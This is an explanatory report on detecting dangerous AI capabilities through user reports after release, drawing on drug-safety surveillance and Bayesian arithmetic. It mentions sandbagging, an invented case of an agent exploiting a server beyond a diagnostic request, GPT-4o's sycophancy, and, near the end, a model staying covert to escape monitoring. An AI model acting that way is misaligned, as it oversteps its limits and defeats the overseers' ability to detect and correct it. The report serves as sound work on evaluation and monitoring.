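# User reports as a way to detect dangerous AI capabilities after release

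## What a user report can reveal about a released model

An organic user report is an unsolicited account of what an AI model did when someone used it for their own purposes. Such reports are common. For example, a programmer might write on a forum that a chatbot found a security hole in her code, or a customer might complain to the developer that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools) deleted his files.

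Developers and some outside organisations test models before release, but their tests miss things. Users of a popular model might catch some of these, because they try many more things with it than a test team can. Misses matter most when they involve dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems.

A capability differs from a propensity, which is how readily a model does something in ordinary use. A model may be able to write a working attack on a bank's server and yet almost never do so, because its developer trained it to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, concludes that current tests measure both unreliably. Developers nonetheless base important decisions on these tests. Under the OpenAI safety framework that the review describes, an ability that could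 amplify existing routes to severe harm is rated "High" and requires security controls and safeguards. An ability that could open unprecedented routes is rated "Critical", which requires OpenAI to halt further development until the safeguards meet a stricter standard. If testers overlook the ability, the framework doesn't trigger any of these measures.

### How testers measure hacking ability

Tests of hacking ability range from small puzzles to mock attacks on whole networks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of narrow tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system, for example by reverse engineering a program (working out what it does without its source code). These tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack requires.

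Cyber ranges come closer to a real attack. They are simulated networks in which the model starts from initial access and has to chain many steps together. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* uses a 32-step range that imitates a corporate network and a seven-step range that imitates an industrial control system. The ranges AISI described in 2026 had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model that completes one might still fail against a company that monitors its network.

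Some testers now try AI models on real products. Irregular, a firm that tests the hacking skills of AI models, set OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to work on real software and hardware for *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the top difficulty class. These figures describe what the models did in one set-up, and whether they also describe the most the models can do depends on how hard the testers pushed them.

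### Why the tests miss things

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by writing better prompts, supplying tools, allowing repeated attempts or using more computing power. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about a test configuration. The audit cites work by the evaluation group METR in which changing the elicitation made much more difference on certain agentic tasks than changing the model version.

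The results of hacking tests now depend heavily on how many tokens a model may use. Tokens are the small fragments of text that models read and write, and testers usually cap their number. Until late 2025 the cap hardly mattered, because many models got stuck early and extra tokens didn't help. In March 2026 AISI, working with Irregular, reported that recent models could make productive use of token limits 10 to 50 times the usual test settings, and solved some tasks for the first time with these higher limits. When AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on its cyber ranges, each doubling of the token limit led to roughly the same amount of further progress, and the researchers saw no plateau.

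AISI then ran tests in other fields with large token budgets, including software engineering, mathematics and health care, and published the results in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, which covers 289 software and hacking tasks, agents used thousands of tokens on work that takes a human expert a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. AISI set a cap of 100 million tokens when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on its ranges in April 2026. By those figures, the cap was enough for hour-long tasks but at least ten times too small for week-long ones. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap. It also failed to finish a range built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure reveals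 little about its skill with the equipment.

A larger budget does not help on every task. On a medical benchmark, all the models levelled off within the standard limit. The gain is largest where an agent can check its own work, by running code or trying an exploit, so tests with a fixed limit understate hacking ability more than almost any other ability.

User reports can also reveal rare successes that testers miss, because users make many more attempts. If a model succeeds at an attack once in a thousand tries, testers who make ten tries have about a 1% chance of seeing it succeed. Ten thousand users who try once each will almost certainly produce at least one success, though someone still has to notice and report it.

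Testers also run short of time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a week or less. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators can often find only the obvious weaknesses, because they usually cannot design new tests, build software around the model or repeat runs that failed. They may therefore miss a dangerous capability that the model has, which is called a false negative. Longer access also has a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model during testing and release a different version from the one tested.

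Other abilities arise only after testing, when developers and customers connect a model to web browsers, databases or other models. They also write scaffolding, the surrounding software that feeds the model instructions and carries out its actions. Charnock and colleagues note that scaffolding can change performance significantly while the model stays the same. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that evaluators may allow a model less computing power, fewer attempts and weaker tools than later users realistically will. A result that was accurate when the test was run may therefore become wrong within months, even if the model has not changed.

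Tests can also miss a model's propensities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores barely differed from those of more reliable models. In other experiments, models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging.

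Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief by Lindsey Gailmard, Drew Spence and Daniel Ho, argues that the most serious risks often emerge only after release and that models continue to surprise even their developers. That may well be right, but a developer's surprise doesn't prove that a user noticed the ability first or that the developer learned of it from someone's post.

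### The forms a report takes

Organic user reports come in four main forms, which differ in how much a reader can check. A post on social media or a forum is usually written quickly and gives little detail. It may be just a paragraph and a screenshot, with no record of the exact model version or how much the user helped the model.

A bug report goes to the people who maintain a piece of software. It may concern the AI product itself or a flaw that a model found in another program. A good report includes a reproducer, which is a file or set of steps that lets the maintainers repeat the result.

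A user's complaint to the company is not public, but the company, unlike outsiders, can often look up the session in question. Incident databases, which are public catalogues of AI failures and harms, often rely on news coverage or other public sources. Ziosi and colleagues caution that their entries may reflect what drew the most public attention rather than what was most likely or most severe.

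Commissioned red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) falls outside the definition, because somebody asked for the findings.

### Four claims in one thread

In an invented example, a system administrator writes on a forum that she gave a newly released model access to a copy of her firm's file server and asked it why some staff could not log in. When she came back from lunch, the model had found an unknown flaw in the server software, written code to exploit it and logged itself in as administrator. Someone replies that criminals are already using the model this way. Someone else replies that his company lost its files to such an attack last week.

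Suppose an administrator posts that a model found a new flaw in a server and wrote code to exploit it. One genuine case is enough to show that the model can do this, at least with those tools. A checker would want the session log, the model version and the exploit code, and would run the code against a fresh copy of the server. She would also find out whether the flaw was new, since repeating a published attack takes much less ability than discovering one, and whether the administrator had steered the model towards it. If a second run of the same request fails, the post may still be true, because a model's behaviour varies from run to run.

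The administrator asked for a diagnosis and the model carried out a break-in, but her post also cannot show that the model tends to overstep. That would require knowing how many similar requests users made, including those that ended with only a corrected password setting. Developers have ways to estimate how often a model misbehaves. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a developer simulates conversations with an unreleased model as realistically as possible and uses the rate of misbehavior in them as a forecast. After release, the developer checks the forecast by measuring the same rate in real traffic. This method suits propensities in everyday use, but it would probably reveal little about an elaborate attack that hardly any ordinary user requests.

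The reply about criminals alleges misuse, meaning that somebody used the model for a harmful purpose. Evidence of misuse shows who ran the session, whether they had permission to access the target, and what they did with the result. The same log from the administrator could document misuse if the server had belonged to someone else. Misuse also need not involve a dangerous capability, since a fraudster may use a model only to correct the spelling in his emails.

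The man who lost his files is reporting harm. If an AI system caused that harm, the event is an incident. A near miss is an event in which an AI system could have caused harm but did not. To confirm an incident, an investigator needs the company's records of the intrusion and evidence that a model contributed to it. That evidence is harder to get, because an attacker has no reason to leave the prompts behind. What happened during the administrator's lunch break was at most a near miss, because it happened on a copy of the server. Harm by itself is weak evidence of a dangerous capability, because an agent can also cause harm through incompetence, such as by deleting the wrong folder.

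### Waiting for reports and going to look

The thread exists because three people chose to write. Passive reporting means waiting for people to report problems, and drug regulators use it for suspected side effects. Active monitoring means searching for problems, for example by examining usage logs or running new tests on the released model. A lab that searches forums does a little of both, because it is searching for problems but can find only what people decided to post.

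*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts information about released models into three kinds. Model integration and usage information covers where and how heavily models are used, for instance by industry or region. Model hosts, the companies that run the models on their servers, usually have this information. Application usage information covers what people do with a product, and includes activity logs and user feedback. The application's developer usually has it. Impact and incident information covers harms, near misses and wider effects on society, and often comes from observation outside the companies.

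The administrator's post is application usage information, and the lost files belong under impacts and incidents. Even many such posts can't provide integration and usage information, which is where an analyst would first look for the denominator of an incident rate. Stein and colleagues argue for linking these kinds of information so that an analyst could, for example, trace an incident to the logs of the model's reasoning and use them to find a suitable safeguard.

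Outsiders can rarely make that link. Stein and Dunlop observed in *Safe beyond sale* (2024) that worries about competition and privacy limited what hosts would disclose. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had published high-level anonymised usage statistics, but that disclosure remained limited overall. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them on private hardware, so there may be no central log to disclose. For those models, public posts could be among the few signs of what users have got them to do.

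Organic user reports may give early, trustworthy warning of a dangerous capability, or they may only reveal harm that has already happened. Which one they do depends largely on who finds the capability first. Someone like the administrator, who understands what happened, has no reason to hide it and keeps the log, could alert the developer before anyone uses the capability to do damage. A criminal has good reason to keep quiet, so the first public sign may be a victim's complaint.

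## What drug regulators learned from voluntary reports

Drug regulators have relied on voluntary reports since the 1960s, so their records are the longest test of the method. Like AI developers, they can miss rare harms before release, because clinical trials are usually too small to reveal them. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a one-in-four chance of including anyone it harms. Regulators therefore ask doctors and patients to report what happens once the drug is on sale.

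### Thalidomide

Chemie Grünenthal, a West German company, began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries later prescribed it for morning sickness. In December 1961 The Lancet published a short letter from William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney. He wrote that about 1.5% of babies have congenital abnormalities, but that he was seeing multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide during pregnancy. He asked whether other readers had seen the same.

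McBride's famous letter did not stop the sales. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, had warned Grünenthal in mid-November, and the company withdrew the drug in West Germany later that month. Distillers, which sold it in Britain, then withdrew it there about two weeks before the letter appeared. By then thalidomide had been on the market for four years and had injured an estimated 10,000 children or more.

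Doctors could spot the pattern because the typical injury, missing or shortened limbs, was otherwise so rare that a few cases in one hospital stood out. If the drug had instead made miscarriage slightly more common, a single obstetrician would probably never have noticed. Even a good reporter's claims need checking. In 1993 an Australian medical tribunal found McBride guilty of scientific fraud over animal experiments with a different drug.

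After thalidomide, the World Health Organization (WHO) set up an international programme to monitor side effects. The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark were the first countries with voluntary reporting systems, according to *Pharmacists' Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*.

### From report to signal to investigation

The British system, the Yellow Card scheme, began in 1964 and is named after the cards on which doctors wrote their reports. The medicines regulator now accepts online reports from patients as well as health professionals. Reporters need only suspect that a drug caused a reaction. The regulator asks for reports of all suspected reactions to new medicines, and of mainly serious reactions to established ones.

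The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected drug reports in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), and it runs a separate Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which replaces FAERS and displays the VAERS data. Before then, it processed about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, which also covered products such as medical devices, food and tobacco.

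Reporters describe the same symptom in many ways, so the FDA database uses codes from a standard medical dictionary to let staff count matching reports together. Staff screen the database regularly, and when they see a pattern that might point to a serious risk, they log it as a potential signal and begin an evaluation. The FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* lists these signals every quarter, with a warning that a listing does not mean the agency has found the drug at fault. The evaluation may end with no action, a new warning on the label, a demand for more data or, at worst, the withdrawal of the drug.

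Assessors also have to judge whether a drug caused the event in each report, and many use a scale from the WHO's monitoring centre in Uppsala. As *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)'s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization* describes it, a causal link is "unlikely" if the timing makes it improbable, "possible" if the timing fits but something else could explain the event, and "probable" if the timing fits and there is no other explanation.

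Voluntary reports prompted an investigation of RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine that was withdrawn little more than a year after it was licensed. In the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, against one of about 4,600 infants in the comparison group. Chance could explain that difference, and the FDA licensed the vaccine in August 1998. By July 1999 VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants. The CDC advised doctors to suspend use while it investigated, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. Later estimates put the risk at around one in 10,000. The 15 reports justified the pause, but studies comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated infants were needed to establish the link.

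### What a count of reports leaves out

Most side effects are never reported to a regulator. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of under-reporting from 12 countries. These studies had found side effects by other means, such as monitoring patients in hospitals and general practices, and then estimated how many had gone unreported. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* gives the review's median under-reporting rate as 94% across 43 estimates, with the middle half of the estimates between 82% and 98%.

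Doctors report the worst reactions only slightly more reliably than others. Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 85% of specific serious reactions to particular drugs went unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Canada's national programme received reports of only 4% of the country's 674 cases over six years. At one Australian centre, by contrast, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file.

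Because the gaps are so uneven, an analyst cannot estimate the true number of cases by multiplying every count by the same factor. She would have to multiply the Canadian count by 25 and the Australian one by 1.4, and she would learn those factors only from a separate study. The share of cases that get reported can also change over time. In October 2026 the US health department announced a plan to reimburse doctors who report suspected vaccine side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). If the payments work, reports will rise even if vaccine safety hasn't changed.

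Publicity has the same effect, known as stimulated reporting. The FDA warns that both publicity and the time a product has been on sale can influence the number of reports. In an extreme case in New Zealand, the manufacturer of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, changed the tablets' inactive ingredients in 2007. The regulator had received 14 reports about the drug in 30 years, and it received more than 1,400 over the next 18 months. Tests found nothing wrong with the new tablets' active ingredient. Kate Faasse and colleagues at the University of Auckland later found that reports rose after television news items about the tablets, particularly reports of the symptoms mentioned in the broadcasts.

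Some of those patients may have had real reactions that they would not otherwise have reported, while others probably blamed the tablets for ordinary tiredness or headaches. Regulators cannot tell the two groups apart from the count alone, but if they ignored every surge that followed a news story, they would miss real problems.

The FDA also warns that its database contains many duplicates, that some reports lack necessary information, and that nobody has verified what the reports allege. It says the reports cannot be used to estimate how often a side effect occurs. One reason is that the database does not record how many people took the drug without a problem.

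### Comparing reports with other reports

Regulators use disproportionality statistics to partly make up for not knowing how many people use a product. These measure whether one product accounts for an unusually large share of some kind of report. The same arithmetic would work for AI models. Suppose a regulator holds 10,000 user reports, 1,000 of them about model A, and some of the reports mention a particular hacking capability.

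| | Mention the capability | Do not mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other models | c = 60 | d = 8,940 | 9,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides model A's share of such reports by the share for the other models:

PRR = (a / (a + b)) ÷ (c / (c + d)) = (30 / 1,000) ÷ (60 / 9,000) = 4.5

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, so it divides the reports that mention the capability by those that do not:

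ROR = (a / b) ÷ (c / d) = (30 / 970) ÷ (60 / 8,940) ≈ 4.6

A value of 1 means the capability comes up equally often in reports about model A and in reports about the others. The two ratios are close here because few reports mention the capability. In 2001 Stephen Evans and colleagues published a rule of thumb that drug regulators still use. It treats a result as a possible signal if there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2, and the chi-squared value is at least 4. The chi-squared value measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. The result for model A easily meets all three criteria, with a chi-squared value of about 55.

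Suppose that one of the 30 reports goes viral and 40 people send in copies of it. Model A then has 70 reports of the capability out of 1,040, so its PRR jumps to about 10 and its ROR to nearly 11, even though the model has not changed. A confidence interval does not help, because its formula assumes that each report describes a separate event. The 95% interval for the ROR moves from 3.0–7.2 to 7.6–15.3, so the copies make the signal look stronger and more certain.

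The original 30 reports may also have included duplicates. If they described only ten events, with three reports for each, removing the duplicates would cut the PRR from 4.5 to about 1.5, below the threshold.

Irrelevant reports can hide a signal. If model A had an outage and 1,000 customers complained about it, the 30 reports would be out of 2,000 and the PRR would fall to 2.25. The ratio also misses anything all the products have in common. If every leading model learned the same hacking technique within a few months, and 3% of the reports about each one mentioned it, the PRR would be 1. An analyst would have to compare this year's reports with last year's to see the change. This weakness probably matters more for AI than for drugs, because competing developers' models often gain similar abilities at around the same time.

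### Looking for side effects on Twitter and Facebook

Social media seemed to offer a way around under-reporting, because patients already complain there about their medicines without filling in a form. WEB-RADR, a European project of regulators, drug companies and universities, tested the idea on a large scale. Caster, Dietrich and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection*, took 75 drugs and used two sets of known side effects as an answer key, one of 200 previously validated safety signals and one of 62 FDA changes to drug labels.

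The team gathered 4.3 million posts for the first set of drugs and 2.0 million for the second, all from March 2012 to March 2015. Software picked out the names of drugs and symptoms. The researchers then used simple counts and disproportionality statistics, including the PRR. They did the same with VigiBase, the WHO's global database of side-effect reports, for the same three years.

They scored each method by the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve. This area is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen real side effect above a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. They also checked how many known side effects each source would have flagged before those effects were established.

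| | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, validated signals | 0.47–0.53 | 0.64–0.69 |
| Area under the curve, label changes | 0.48–0.53 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Flagged early, of 200 validated signals | 31 (16%) at best | 66 (33%) |
| Flagged early, of 62 label changes | 4 (6%) at best | 17 (27%) |

The social media results were thus about as good as guessing. Caster and colleagues concluded that this kind of broad search performs poorly and should not replace other safety work. VigiBase did better, but it still flagged only a third of the known side effects in advance, at most. The comparison may have favoured VigiBase somewhat, because drug companies had probably found many of the validated signals through ordinary side-effect reports.

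Golder, O'Connor and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*. They reviewed 60 studies that compared social media with another source, and the researchers behind 47 of them supported using it as a supplement. They object that WEB-RADR found side effects mainly by matching strings of text, which was crude even at the time. Patients seldom use the words on a drug label, so a program that looks for "insomnia" misses a post about being up all night. Language models can now read such posts much better, so a repeat of the test would probably give a better score.

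Still, 47 favourable conclusions out of 60 is weaker support than it sounds. Golder and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies. Only 13 of the 60 tried to separate people's own experiences from other mentions of a side effect, and only six mentioned trying to exclude bots or spam. Social media also appeared to reveal more new side effects when researchers compared it with a database last updated in 2015 than when they compared it with current sources.

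The evidence that social media gives earlier warnings has a similar problem. *The Use of Social Media in Detecting Drug Safety–Related New Black Box* reviews 14 studies, most of which found signals, mainly in health forums, between three months and nine years before regulators acted. But those studies looked back at drugs that regulators had eventually acted on. Someone monitoring thousands of drugs today does not know which complaints will matter and also has to deal with false alarms.

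Better software also cannot find reactions that people do not post about. *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?* (Duh, Cremieux and colleagues, 2016) compared reviews on a patient website with FAERS reports. Among cases of muscle pain with the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, 2.5% were serious on the website, against 38.2% in FAERS. The people posting were also about ten years younger on average. The French project Vigi4Med, which Golder and colleagues describe, collected 60 million posts from 22 medical forums and checked 5,149 by hand. The posts contained less detail and fewer serious reactions than the national database, but more unexpected ones.

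This suggests that searching social media for AI behaviours will turn up many odd and minor ones and few severe ones. A search on a narrow question may work better. Even the WEB-RADR researchers saw value in social media for some neglected areas, such as drug use during pregnancy.

### Where the analogy with drugs breaks down

Counts of user reports about AI models have almost the same weaknesses as counts of drug reports. Users of AI models also leave most events unreported, copy one another and don't report the sessions that went well. The main difference is that one confirmed case is enough to show that a model has a capability. Drug regulators usually need a comparison group to show that a drug caused a headache or heart attack, because people also have these without taking any drug.

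Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argue that some single cases prove that a drug caused a reaction, without further study. One of their examples is a kidney stone made mostly of the drug itself, which could not have formed if the patient had not taken it. They caution that a stone containing only a little of the drug may have formed for another reason and picked up the drug along the way. A hacking session can be just as ambiguous if an expert user supplied the crucial idea and the model only wrote the code. Aronson and Hauben also note that even a definitive case does not show how common the reaction is, so regulators still need studies to measure that.

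Propensities therefore resemble ordinary side effects much more than capabilities do, and disproportionality could at least help identify which propensities to measure. The statistic is close to useless for a rare and dangerous capability. The first genuine report might be one among 10,000. Under the 2001 rule of thumb, it would not count as a possible signal until two more arrived, so someone has to read it and recognise its importance.

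In medicine, the person who decides that an event is worth reporting is often a doctor. McBride had delivered many babies and knew what was normal. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* notes that many signals still begin with a clinician's decision to report. Most AI users have no equivalent expert to make that judgment. A security professional may recognise an extraordinary exploit, but someone with less experience could miss it or mistake routine output for one.

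Some AI users also have more reason to stay silent than patients or doctors do. A patient with a rash has little reason to hide it, and busy doctors under-report mostly because of time and habit. Concealment in drug safety has come mainly from drug companies. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases in which companies disguised the nature of reactions that they reported to regulators. AI developers could have similar motives, but criminals also gain from silence, and a legitimate researcher who finds a software flaw may wait to report until the software's maker has fixed it. The most capable users may therefore be the slowest to report.

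Drug regulators also know which product they are investigating. A tablet bought in March normally contains the same substance as one bought in May, manufacturers need approval for significant changes, and a VAERS report includes the vaccine's brand and batch. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) takes VAERS as one model for collecting reports about AI, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also favours adverse event reporting. But an AI product can change overnight without its users being told.

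Dai and colleagues describe such a case from April 2025, when OpenAI quietly updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained online that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and about a week later the company reversed the update. The complaints were effective partly because the behaviour was widespread and easy to share. But anyone who tried to check one of those posts in ChatGPT the day after the reversal would have been testing a different model.

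## How much a report proves, and how much silence proves

Many users complained about GPT-4o, but far fewer people ask a chatbot to break into a well-defended server. An analyst needs a rough estimate of how many posts about such break-ins to expect before drawing conclusions from one post or from none.

### How many reports to expect

The expected number is a product of four quantities:

Expected reports = users × share who try the task × chance of success × chance that a successful user posts about it recognisably

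"Recognisably" means that a reader could tell from the post what the model did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 100 million users and 1 in 100,000 of them asks it to break into a well-defended server. If 5% of those 1,000 attempts work, there are 50 successes, and if 2% of the successful users post about it, the expected number of reports is one. A posting rate of 2% is lower than the roughly 6% of side effects that typically reach drug regulators, but nobody asks AI users to report break-ins.

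If users decide independently whether to post, the chance of seeing no reports is about e^(−E), where E is the expected number of reports and e is about 2.718. Even when E = 1, there is a 37% chance of seeing no reports.

Silence is therefore weak evidence against the capability. There will be no genuine reports if the model cannot do the task, but there is also a 37% chance of none if it can. Silence divides the odds that the model has the capability by about 2.7, so an analyst who began at 50% should end at 27%.

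Now suppose that most of the people who try are criminals, and only 1 in 10,000 successful users posts. If fifty people broke into servers with the model's help, the expected number of reports would fall to 0.005. The forums would almost certainly look the same as if nobody had succeeded, so finding no reports lowers the analyst's estimate only from 50% to 49.9%.

The other inputs matter too. Each row below changes one thing about the first example.

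| Change to the example | Expected reports | Chance of at least one | Silence divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 63% | 2.7 |
| Half of attempts succeed | 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |
| 1% of attempts succeed | 0.2 | 18% | 1.2 |
| Half of the successful users never post | 0.5 | 39% | 1.6 |
| The attempts take a year and the analyst looks after four weeks | 0.08 | 7% | 1.08 |
| 1 in 10,000 successful users posts | 0.005 | 0.5% | 1.005 |

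Silence could nearly rule out a model that breaks into such servers half the time, but not one that does so only occasionally. Silence divides the odds that a model has a capability by 20 when an analyst would have expected about three reports if it did.

Uncertainty about the posting rate makes silence even weaker evidence. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 3.9% or 0.1%. The average is still 2%, but the chance of silence rises from 37% to 55%, because silence is almost certain at the lower rate. Silence then lowers the odds by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.7.

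A developer can estimate some of the four inputs, but outsiders usually have to guess them all. The developer knows roughly how many users it has and can search its logs for attempts. It can also measure the success rate in tests, although reports are supposed to catch what those tests miss.

### Weighing a single claim

When someone does post about a break-in, an analyst can use Bayes' rule to work out how far the evidence should change her mind:

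Odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of this evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose 1 in 200 forum claims like the administrator's is genuine, so the odds are 1 to 199. This figure is also invented, but a low one seems reasonable because posting takes almost no effort and some striking claims did not hold up when someone checked them.

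Suppose also that half of the genuine posts contain a detailed account with screenshots, and so do a tenth of the false ones. Out of 10,000 posts, 50 are genuine and 25 of those have the details, as do 995 of the 9,950 false posts. The details have a likelihood ratio of 5, but they raise the probability that a post is genuine only from 0.5% to about 2.5%.

A reproducer, meaning exploit code that works when a stranger runs it on a fresh server, is much better evidence. Suppose 80% of genuine posts include one, compared with 0.4% of false posts. The likelihood ratio is then 200, and the probability that a post with a reproducer is genuine rises to about 50%. Of the 10,000 posts, 40 genuine ones and about 40 false ones would include a reproducer.

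A post with working code can still be false, because the poster may have written the exploit himself. A checker therefore also wants the session log. If, among posts with working code, true claims are 20 times as likely as false ones to come with a log, the combined likelihood ratio is 4,000 and the claim is about 95% likely to be true.

How much a report proves also depends on how likely the claim was to be true beforehand. If one in five of a security researcher's past claims was genuine, the same detailed account with screenshots would raise the probability that her next claim is genuine from 20% to 56%.

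### How bias changes the numbers

How often people attempt dangerous tasks with a model depends partly on who uses it. A model popular with schoolchildren will probably attract fewer serious hacking attempts than one that security firms pay for. If the first has no reports and the second has ten, the difference may come from their users rather than their capabilities. Criminals may also rarely attempt the hardest tasks, since someone who can buy a stolen password and log in has little need to discover a new flaw. A lack of sophisticated attacks is therefore weak evidence that the model could not help with one.

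The posting rate depends on what the user has to show and what she risks by showing it. Dai and colleagues point out that social media reveals the kinds of problems that can go viral. An absurdly flattering reply fits in a screenshot, but an intrusion may take hours and fill thousands of lines of log. An intrusion may also be a crime, which gives the user a reason not to post about it. The posting rate may be close to zero for malicious actors like those in Anthropic's (2026) case studies, who used its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026.

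Rewards for exaggeration make false claims more common, which lowers the starting odds that a post is genuine. They also make detailed accounts and screenshots weaker evidence, because people who exaggerate learn what readers find convincing. If 40% of false posts included both, instead of 10%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 5 to 1.25, and such a post would have only a 0.6% chance of being genuine. Language models probably make this worse, since anyone can use one to write a plausible technical account of a break-in that never happened.

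Copied reports can look like independent evidence. If three people who don't know of each other each give evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, the ratios multiply to 125 and the probability rises to 39%. If two of them only repeated the first person's story, it stays at 2.5%. But a reply to a viral post can add evidence of its own. Dai and colleagues describe research on "everyday algorithm auditing", in which social media users raise a problem and others then help validate it. Someone who runs the same request in a fresh session and gets the same result adds real evidence, even if she only tried it because of the first post.

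When failures go unreported, readers can't tell how often the model succeeds. In the first example, they see one success and none of the 950 failures. They can also mistake luck for skill. Suppose 1,000 programmers use a model to check their code, and it flags the same common flaw in every program. If 30 of the programs have that flaw, 30 people can truthfully post that the model found a real flaw in their code.

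Reports about propensities have the further problem that some users deliberately provoke the behaviour they post about. Dai and colleagues found that some of the GPT-4o complaints showed dangerous replies that users had elicited on purpose. Such posts do not show how often the model behaves that way unprovoked.

Commercial interests can affect almost any of these numbers. A firm that sells AI security testing may credit its model with a flaw an employee found, or leave out the thousands of false alarms its staff discarded. A developer may want its model to look powerful to customers and safe to regulators. An analyst should therefore ask what a company would have published if the result had been the opposite.

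### When developers argue from silence

Anthropic has used the absence of bad reports as evidence that its models are safe, most clearly in its *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, which covers Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

Anthropic argues that people had used its earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, so widely that it would probably have seen warning signs if any of them had consistently pursued harmful goals of its own. For these signs it relies on its own monitoring, outside research and users, who can click a thumbs-down button, send an email or post on social media. Even where it does not monitor a model directly, it expects to hear about a significant fraction of the most serious incidents from the people affected.

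A lack of reports is stronger evidence against a harmful propensity than against hacking ability, because a model with harmful goals might act on them during ordinary work, without anyone attempting anything unusual. Suppose 100 million users have one session each and the model does something visibly harmful in one session out of 1,000. Even if users notice and report only one in 10,000 of those 100,000 events, we would expect ten reports, so receiving none would be very surprising.

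The calculation fails if the model hides what it does. Anthropic acknowledges that a model might decide it could not risk being caught and do nothing noticeable for months after release. It considers this very unlikely for current models, because it would expect to have seen clumsier attempts first. The assumption that models aren't hiding what they do became more important in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, whose first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company concedes many of its other claims would fail if that one were false.

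Anthropic also admits that it can monitor its models much less effectively at other organisations than at its own offices. That makes the argument weakest for customers who keep their work secret, such as governments.

Silence about an old model is evidence about a new one only if the two are similar. Anthropic says that Opus 4.6 is close enough to Opus 4.5 in training and ability for this inference, but warns that this kind of argument cannot show in advance that all its future models will be safe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written with access to confidential information about the training, says the changes were plausibly too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6.

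METR nonetheless gave some weight to silence about Opus 4.6 itself. It agreed that the risk was very low, and wrote that it was confident partly because the model had been public for weeks without major incidents or "dramatic new capability demonstrations". A few weeks of silence is normally weak evidence about a rare capability, as the four-week row in the table shows. The silence METR cited is probably somewhat stronger evidence, because researchers have a reason to publish dramatic new abilities quickly: doing so gains them attention. But it offers little reassurance about an ability that only attackers have found.

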